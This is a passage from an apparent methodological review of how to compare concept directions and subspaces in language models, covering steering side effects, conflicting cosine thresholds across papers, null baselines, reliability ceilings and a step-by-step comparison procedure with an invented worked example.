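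$$\Delta_{A \to B} = -(g^{\top}a)(a^{\top}h_B), \qquad \Delta_{B \to A} = -(g^{\top}b)(b^{\top}h_A).$$

The cosine between $a$ and $b$ appears in neither formula and matters only indirectly. Requests in category B tend to express $b$, so they are more likely to express $a$ if the two directions are similar. The factor $g^{\top}a$ measures how much the decision depends on the ablated direction, and it can differ greatly between the two categories.

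Sharma and colleagues estimate this dependence with decision coupling, their term for the principal angle between a category's subspace and the subspace of the refuse-or-comply decision. They report that strong side effects occurred mainly when two categories overlapped and the ablated one was closely aligned with the decision. The individual results fit this pattern less closely. The table gives the smaller of the two principal angles for each category and the change in the margin, averaged over requests from all five categories, both measured eight layers from the output.

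| Ablated category | Gemma-2-9B: angle | Gemma-2-9B: mean effect | Mistral-7B: angle | Mistral-7B: mean effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 37° | +3.3 | 72° | -1.5 |
| Against policy | 49° | -7.8 | 65° | -15.4 |
| Harmful | 57° | -0.3 | 73° | -0.2 |
| Deceptive or malicious | 75° | -7.5 | 35° | -0.5 |
| Sexual | 80° | +0.9 | 56° | -16.9 |

In Mistral-7B, the category most closely aligned with the decision had one of the weakest effects, while in Gemma-2-9B, one of the least aligned categories had nearly the strongest effect. Principal angles have no sign, so they can't show whether an ablation will raise or lower refusal. The paper's main text associates small angles with large effects, but an appendix on the larger models reports the opposite for several of them.

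In Gemma-2-9B, the choice of ablated subspace accounts for 99% of the variance among the 25 effects, which leaves very little for any measure of similarity between pairs of categories to explain. Ablating the against-policy subspace lowered the margin by 6.7 to 8.7 in every category, and ablating the copyright subspace raised it by 2.9 to 3.8 in every category.

### How strong is the correlation with overlap?

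The correlation between the overlap score and the size of the side effect was 0.43 in Llama-3-8B (accounting for 18% of the variance), 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B (3%) and 0.21 in Mistral-7B (5%). Among the larger models, it was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and about 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, while Mistral-Small-24B did not follow the pattern. Each correlation for the smaller models uses 240 values, from 20 ordered pairs of categories at 12 layers. Neighbouring layers give similar results and both orders of a pair have the same overlap, so these values are weaker evidence than 240 independent ones.

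The correlation also depends on how much of the decision component the researchers remove. In Llama-3-8B it fell from 0.54 with one component removed to 0.43 with two and 0.02 with four. Overlap may therefore have predicted side effects in that model partly because the category subspaces still contained some of the decision.

The relationship could be stronger than it appears, because the subspaces are estimated unreliably. When Sharma and colleagues resampled the training examples and extracted the subspaces again, each category's overlap with itself averaged 0.69 in Llama-3-8B, 0.40 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.33 in Mistral-7B. They call the subspaces stable because these values are hundreds of times higher than the uniform null. But the overlap between different categories at the same layer averaged 0.54, 0.31 and 0.31 in the same models. In Mistral-7B, a category's subspace therefore overlapped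 with a new estimate of itself barely more than with the subspaces of other categories. Resampled data sets also share many examples, so subspaces from separate samples would agree even less.

Another problem is that the researchers removed the decision component before computing overlap, but ablated the original subspaces, which still contained it. This mismatch may explain some of the odder results. In a second set of experiments, on sycophancy, the subspaces for mathematics and science in Gemma-2-9B had an overlap of 0.84. Ablating the mathematics subspace made the model less sycophantic on all five topics, by 2.3 to 3.8 units of the margin. Ablating the science subspace had little effect on most topics and made the model more sycophantic on matters of opinion, by 1.7 units.

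### Features that interfere without interacting

Sparse autoencoder features are supposed to represent one concept each, so we might expect steering with one to leave other concepts unchanged. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025, *From Isolation to Entanglement*) tested this on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained several kinds of autoencoder and found that most features responded to only one of the four concepts. They then steered with the feature most correlated with each concept value, such as positive sentiment or past tense, and used probes at the final layer to measure what changed.

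Steering was much less selective than the features' responses suggested. The researchers divided the change in the intended concept by the total change in all values of the other concepts. This ratio averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and the training data. At 0.25, the unintended changes add up to about four times the intended one, though they are spread over several values.

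When the researchers steered with two features at once, however, the change in a concept almost exactly equalled the sum of the changes from steering with each feature alone, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. Interactions between features therefore didn't cause the unintended effects, which are what one would expect if each feature's vector had a nonzero inner product with the gradients of several concepts. Making the vectors perpendicular to one another would not make them perpendicular to those gradients, so it would not prevent the unintended effects.

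### Lower similarity and less interference in image models

*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for steering image models, provides evidence that angles are useful. It compares 16 ways of extracting concept directions from a model's final representation of an image, which avoids the complications of later layers and multiple tokens. One of its data sets, CelebA, contains photographs of faces labelled with attributes such as smiling and baldness. For each attribute, the researchers recorded the highest cosine between its direction and that of any other attribute. They also measured robustness, the worst-case share of a direction's accuracy at detecting its own attribute that remained after they ablated another attribute's direction.

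Methods that gave lower cosines gave more robust directions, but this follows largely from the definitions. If two directions are perpendicular, ablating one leaves the reading along the other unchanged, so robustness is perfect by construction.

A better test measures what the researchers call collateral damage. They ablated an attribute's direction from images that lacked the attribute, then measured how much this changed the accuracy of a separate classifier that identified the person's sex. The table gives averages over 39 attributes for five methods, using the image model DINOv2.

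| Extraction method | Highest cosine with another attribute | Robustness | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (a linear probe) | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Logistic probe | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Difference in means | 0.82 | 0.82 | 15.3 |
| AurA | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| AurA on autoencoder features | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.01 |

The first three methods fit the idea that similar directions cause more interference. The difference in means probably did so much damage because attributes like baldness are more common in one sex, so the directions for those attributes include part of the difference between men and women. Probes can reduce this overlap.

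The last two methods don't fit the pattern. AurA weights each coordinate by how well it separates images with and without the attribute, and sets negative weights to zero, which by itself raises the cosines between directions. When applied to autoencoder features, it gave nearly identical directions for some attributes, but ablating them barely affected the classifier. Ablating similar directions can do no damage if the classifier doesn't depend on what they share. Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that measurements on the vectors alone don't predict the results of steering. They compared extraction methods, so we can't tell from their results whether, within a given method, the pairs of concepts with the highest cosines interfere most.

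### Predicting side effects across 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues made that comparison between pairs of concepts. They extracted difference-in-means directions for a wide range of behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept the 47 to 52 per model that reliably changed their own behaviour. Braun found that cosines among the training differences can help predict whether a direction will do this, but its side effects on other behaviours are a separate question. To measure them, Ong and colleagues steered with each direction at five strengths on 96 prompts, and another language model rated every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. The side effect of one behaviour on another is how much the second behaviour's rating changed as steering with the first behaviour's direction got stronger.

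Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007. When steering towards each of two behaviours significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

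Cosine similarity gives the same value in either order, so it must get one of the two signs wrong in each such pair. It could still get 87% to 91% of the signs right across all the pairs with significant effects both ways, so its low explanatory power must also reflect what the later layers do with each direction. The researchers tried five variants of the cosine, and the best explained 23% of the variation. Whitening the activations first worked best in the two Gemma models, while the ordinary cosine worked best in Qwen, so the best variant couldn't be identified without measuring the side effects.

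Steering tended to make the model either more elaborate, with more initiative and explanation, or more terse. This single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in side effects. Two behaviours with perpendicular directions can therefore change together if steering along either direction makes the answers more elaborate. The size of a side effect depended mostly on the behaviour affected. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments it depended mostly on the subspace ablated, probably because they measured the same refuse-or-comply decision in every category.

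The results for refusal conflict with earlier evidence. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that, across six models, a steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction correlated with its effect on safety. The cosines fell into two clusters. But Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a direction's cosine with refusal and its effect on refusal. Perhaps the cosine distinguishes vectors that clearly support refusal from those that clearly oppose it, but is of little use for the many behaviours in between.

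Cosines may also help predict what happens when researchers steer with two vectors at once. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) combined language vectors with behaviour vectors. In Qwen2.5-32B, adding one of the behaviour vectors made language steering less successful only in German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors had the highest cosines with that behaviour vector in the late layers. This suggests a link, but two languages in one model are not much evidence.

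Ong and colleagues had more success with a method that takes the later layers into account. From ordinary text, without any steering, they learned a map $T$ that estimates how a change at the steering layer will appear four or five layers later. They also trained a probe for each behaviour at that later layer. To predict the effect of steering with $v_i$ on behaviour $j$, they pass the steering vector through the map and read the result with the probe's weights $w_j$:

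$$\text{predicted direction of change} = \mathrm{sign}\big(w_j^{\top}\,T(v_i)\big).$$

This prediction can change when the two behaviours swap roles, and it can be nonzero even when their directions are perpendicular. It was right for 68% to 78% of the side effects that the method flagged as important, well above the simple baselines.

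## What value counts as overlap, and how should a comparison be made?

No single value separates related directions from unrelated ones. Published cut-offs range from a cosine of 0.03 to one of 0.71, partly because they are used to answer different questions. It is better to ask separately whether a value exceeds chance, how close it comes to the highest value that noise allows, how much of each direction is shared, and whether interventions confirm that the directions have a common effect.

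### Incompatible thresholds

In the comparison of six fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a projection shorter than 0.3 counted as near-orthogonal and an angle below 45 degrees counted as a sign of shared structure. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* set an overlap score of 0.30 in advance as the limit for treating the persona and style subspaces as distinct. Zhong and Li describe cosines of 0.10 to 0.13 as nearly orthogonal, but cosines of -0.18 to -0.28 as anti-correlated.

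Other cut-offs are lower. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) uses a cosine of 0.2 as the boundary of minimal semantic alignment between a steering vector and a prompt. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) treats a cosine above 0.05 as more than three standard deviations from chance. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* uses a limit of 0.03, or two standard deviations. For subspaces, *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) interprets mean principal angles close to its chance level of 88.7 degrees as near-orthogonal.

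The table converts these rules to a common scale. For the overlap score, the cosine is the root mean square over the principal angles.

| Source | Rule | Cosine | Angle | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Llama fine-tunes | Shared structure | Above 0.71 | Below 45° | Above 50% |
| *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* | Distinct | Below 0.55 | Above 57° | Below 30% |
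| Six Llama fine-tunes | Near-orthogonal | Below 0.30 | Above 73° | Below 9% |
| *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* | Boundary of minimal alignment | 0.20 | 78° | 4% |
| Zhong and Li | Nearly orthogonal | 0.10 to 0.13 | 83° to 84° | 1% to 2% |
| *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* | Beyond chance | Above 0.05 | Below 87° | Above 0.25% |
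| *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* | Beyond chance | Above 0.03 | Below 88° | Above 0.09% |
| *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* | Near-orthogonal | About 0.02 | About 88.7° | About 0.05% |

A cosine of 0.25 is near-orthogonal by the rule for projections, more than minimally aligned by the 0.2 rule, and five times the threshold for exceeding chance by the 0.05 rule. These labels don't all contradict each other, since a small overlap can still exceed chance. But a reader who sees only the label can't tell whether it refers to the size of the overlap or to whether it exceeds chance.

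### Why no fixed number works

How large a cosine arises by chance depends on the model's width. Under the uniform null, a cosine of 0.05 is 3.2 standard deviations from zero at width 4,096 but only 2.5 at width 2,560, the narrowest width to which *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors* applies its rule.

For subspaces, the overlap expected by chance also depends on their rank. At width 4,096, the projection of a random unit vector onto a 369-dimensional subspace typically has length 0.3. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) accounts for rank by drawing 1,000 pairs of random subspaces with the same ranks as the real ones and using the fifth percentile of their smallest principal angles as the cut-off. This method still assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space.

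The extraction method can matter even more. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports cosines between vectors for 136 mathematical concepts in four models. When all the vectors shared one baseline, the mean cosine was 0.68 to 0.84, so even unrelated concepts would often have passed the 45-degree test. Centring the vectors instead, by subtracting the average over all the concepts, brought the mean cosine to zero. This follows from the construction, so it isn't evidence that the concepts are unrelated. But centring also gave the best separation between a concept's parent and unrelated concepts in every model. It introduces a negative bias, but with 136 concepts the bias is only $-1/135$, or about -0.007.

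The right cut-off also depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to replace one steering vector with another needs a very high cosine. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) gives a bound for small steps of equal length along two unit directions with cosine $c$. Their effects on any output can differ by at most

$$\sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

times the largest effect that a step of that length could have. This factor is 0.77 for a cosine of 0.70, 0.57 for 0.84 and still 0.20 for 0.98. Someone who wants to avoid side effects has the opposite problem, because a cosine of 0.25 already moves the activation along the second direction by a quarter of the step.

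### Four questions in place of a threshold

Each of the four questions has its own measurement and supports a different claim.

| Question | Measurement | Claim that the answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Does the value exceed a matched null? | Distance from the null's mean, or a p-value | The directions are more alike than those of unrelated concepts |
| How near is it to the ceiling set by reliability? | Cosine divided by $\sqrt{R_aR_b}$ | Well below 1, the directions differ; near 1, the data can't tell them apart |
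| What share of squared length does it represent? | Squared cosine | One direction lies mostly, or only slightly, along the other |
| Do interventions confirm a shared effect? | Change in both behaviours, compared with controls | Acting on one direction also changes the other behaviour |

Two directions can be clearly related and still clearly different. Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) test these two claims separately in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, which compares directions for the emotional qualities of words in English, Polish and French. To test for a relationship, they shuffled the words' ratings within each language and recomputed the cosine. To test for a difference, they pooled the words of two languages and shuffled the language labels, which shows how similar the directions would be if language made no difference. Every pair was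 aligned beyond chance, but the 95% interval for the cosine between the English and Polish directions for dominance, the sense of being in control, was only 0.64 to 0.72.

A cosine of 0.96 can be evidence of a difference if the ceiling is high enough. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, studied how compressing a model by storing its weights with fewer bits affects a refusal direction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the direction from a 4-bit copy had a cosine of 0.965 with the original. Within the 4-bit copy, directions from two halves of the prompts had a mean cosine of 0.980 (standard deviation 0.005), so noise alone does not explain the lower value. By contrast, the much lower cosine between the anger and surprise directions in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* was close to its ceiling.

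A published cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of another model and its compressed copy should also be compared with the ceiling. Varshney estimates that split halves would have a cosine between 0.958 and 0.998 for samples of 100 to 1,024 prompts of each type. The original study did not report its sample size, so 0.996 could be above or below the ceiling. Even a cosine at the ceiling doesn't prove that nothing changed, so Varshney recommends writing "no detected movement" instead of "preservation" unless the researcher has chosen a margin in advance and shown that any change is smaller.

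The share of squared length describes the geometry well but can be a poor guide to the size of an effect. Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B with 960 random directions, with each direction's strength set to change the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. Directions with a cosine of about 0.30 with the original steering vector share 9% of its squared length, but they had 73% of its effect. Uniformly random directions, with cosines near zero, averaged 26.5% of its effect. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer, and a weakly aligned direction may have needed a larger step to reach the same change on neutral text.

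The effects of steering sometimes match what the angles suggest. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, the direction for sadness was far from those for the other emotions, and steering with it reliably produced sad speech. Steering towards anger or surprise mostly produced speech that a classifier rated as happy, as one might expect given the high cosines among the anger, surprise and happiness directions. But in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors*, several vectors for making a model's written reasoning more faithful had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 in Qwen-3.5 9B, and steering had no effect on that model's behaviour.

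A low cosine can be equally misleading. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes two detectors that worked almost perfectly although their directions had a cosine of only 0.11. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors*, the cosine between text and image vectors had a rank correlation of 0.38 with how well steering transferred between the two. Cosines can therefore help researchers choose which pairs to test, but those pairs still need to be tested.

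### The comparison, step by step

The order of the steps matters, because choices made after seeing the cosine can bias it.

1. State the claim and decide which result would count against it.
2. Fix the layer and token position, and use the same ones for both concepts. If the choice requires data, set some examples aside for it.
3. Collect separate positive and baseline examples for each concept. Match the two sets within each concept on length, topic and style.
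4. Extract both directions with the same method and fix their signs. For subspaces, fix the rank as well.
5. Estimate each direction's reliability from split halves, dividing the baseline examples too.
6. Compute the cosine or the full list of principal angles, and repeat the calculation at neighbouring layers.
7. Build a matched null from unrelated contrasts, repeating any search that the real comparison involved.
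8. Compute a bootstrap interval by resampling the examples and extracting both directions again.
9. Repeat the comparison with a second inner product.
10. Intervene on each direction, measure both behaviours and compare the results with those of matched controls.

Small choices in the second step can change a direction considerably. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) extracted truth directions from the last token of true and false sentences. Without a final full stop, that token is the word that makes the sentence true or false, so the direction partly reflects the difference between two words. With a full stop, the last token is the same in both sentences. The directions from the two versions had a cosine similarity of only 0.47.

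The bootstrap in step 8 needs an adjustment. Resampling adds noise of its own, so the resampled cosines are too low on average. Sikora and colleagues therefore take only the spread from the bootstrap and centre the interval on the observed cosine. They first convert each cosine to $z = \operatorname{artanh}(\cos\theta)$, which keeps the interval between -1 and 1. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the resampled $z$ values, the 95% interval is

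$$\big[\tanh(z_{\text{obs}} - 1.96\,s),\; \tanh(z_{\text{obs}} + 1.96\,s)\big].$$

This interval describes the observed cosine, which noise has lowered. It can therefore exclude 1 even when the true directions are identical, so the researcher should compare it with the ceiling rather than with 1.

Whitening the activations is the obvious choice for the second inner product, and it can change the cosines substantially. In Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues found that the change in their table of cosines after whitening was 82% to 85% as large as the original table. If two concepts appear related under only one of the inner products, the researcher should report both values and limit the claim to the inner product that supports it.

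The last step needs strict controls. When Sharma and colleagues replaced their two-dimensional subspaces with random ones, the effects of ablation were 147 to 319 times smaller. But random planes are weak controls because they contain so little of an activation. Better controls are subspaces that remove about as much of the activation as the real one, or that are computed for unrelated concepts by the same procedure. For steering, Luo and colleagues recommend matching steps by the change they cause on neutral text, because steps of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Reversing the direction is another useful check. In their experiment, this changed the effect from 4.23 to -3.90, which a general disturbance of the model would not explain.

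A negative result requires evidence that the test could have detected an effect. Luo and colleagues suggest steering with directions whose cosine with the original vector is known, to find the smallest cosine at which the test reliably detects an effect.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher compares a toxicity direction with a refusal direction in a model of width 4,096. The positive ends of the two directions correspond to more toxicity and more refusal. The observed cosine is 0.25, and the reliability is 0.6 for the toxicity direction and 0.7 for the refusal direction. Directions for 50 unrelated contrasts give a matched null with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.08.

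| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from zero, uniform null | $0.25 \times \sqrt{4096}$ | 16 standard deviations |
| Distance from zero, matched null | $0.25 / 0.08$ | 3.1 standard deviations |
| Ceiling | $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.7}$ | 0.65 |
| Noise-corrected cosine | $0.25 / 0.65$ | 0.39 |
| Observed shared part | $0.25^2$ | 6% |
| Corrected shared part | $0.39^2$ | 15% |

If the comparison was planned, the researcher can conclude that the two directions are more alike than those of unrelated concepts. Under a normal curve, a cosine as far from zero as 0.25 has a probability of about 1 in 560. However, 50 contrasts are too few to confirm such a small probability, because the p-value is $1/51$, or 0.02, even if none of them reaches 0.25. If the researcher had picked the best of 32 layers, the Bonferroni correction would require 3.16 standard deviations, and 0.25 would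 fall just short. The result would also be weaker if the unrelated contrasts had an average cosine of 0.10, because the observed value would be only 1.9 standard deviations above it.

The researcher can also conclude that the directions differ. If the bootstrap gives $s = 0.05$, the interval for the observed cosine is 0.16 to 0.34, well below the ceiling of 0.65. The corrected cosine is less certain. If the reliabilities were 0.5 and 0.6, it would be 0.46 instead of 0.39, and any confound shared by both directions would inflate it.

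We can use the sign to make a limited prediction about steering. A step of length 10 away from toxicity moves the activation backwards by 2.5 along the estimated refusal direction. Along the true refusal direction, the expected movement is $2.5/\sqrt{0.7}$, or about 3.0. This prediction holds only at the layer where the researcher intervenes.

The directions share only 6% of their squared length, but the value is 16 standard deviations from zero, so it would be wrong to call them independent. These figures are not enough to claim a common mechanism or to predict that suppressing toxicity will make the model refuse less. To support that prediction, the researcher would have to steer away from toxicity and find that refusals fell more than they did with control directions of matched strength. Steering with the refusal direction and measuring toxicity would be a separate test and could give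 a different result.

### What a report should disclose

- The model, its width, the layer, the token position and how the researcher chose them.
- The extraction method, the number of examples, and whether the concepts share any examples or baselines.
- The signed cosine, or the rank of each subspace and the full list of principal angles.
- Each direction's reliability, with the raw cosine next to the corrected one.
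- How the null was built, its mean and spread, the number of draws, and every comparison tried.
- The confidence interval and the unit of resampling.
- The result under each inner product.
- The strength of each intervention, its effect on both behaviours, and the results of the controls, including tests that found nothing.
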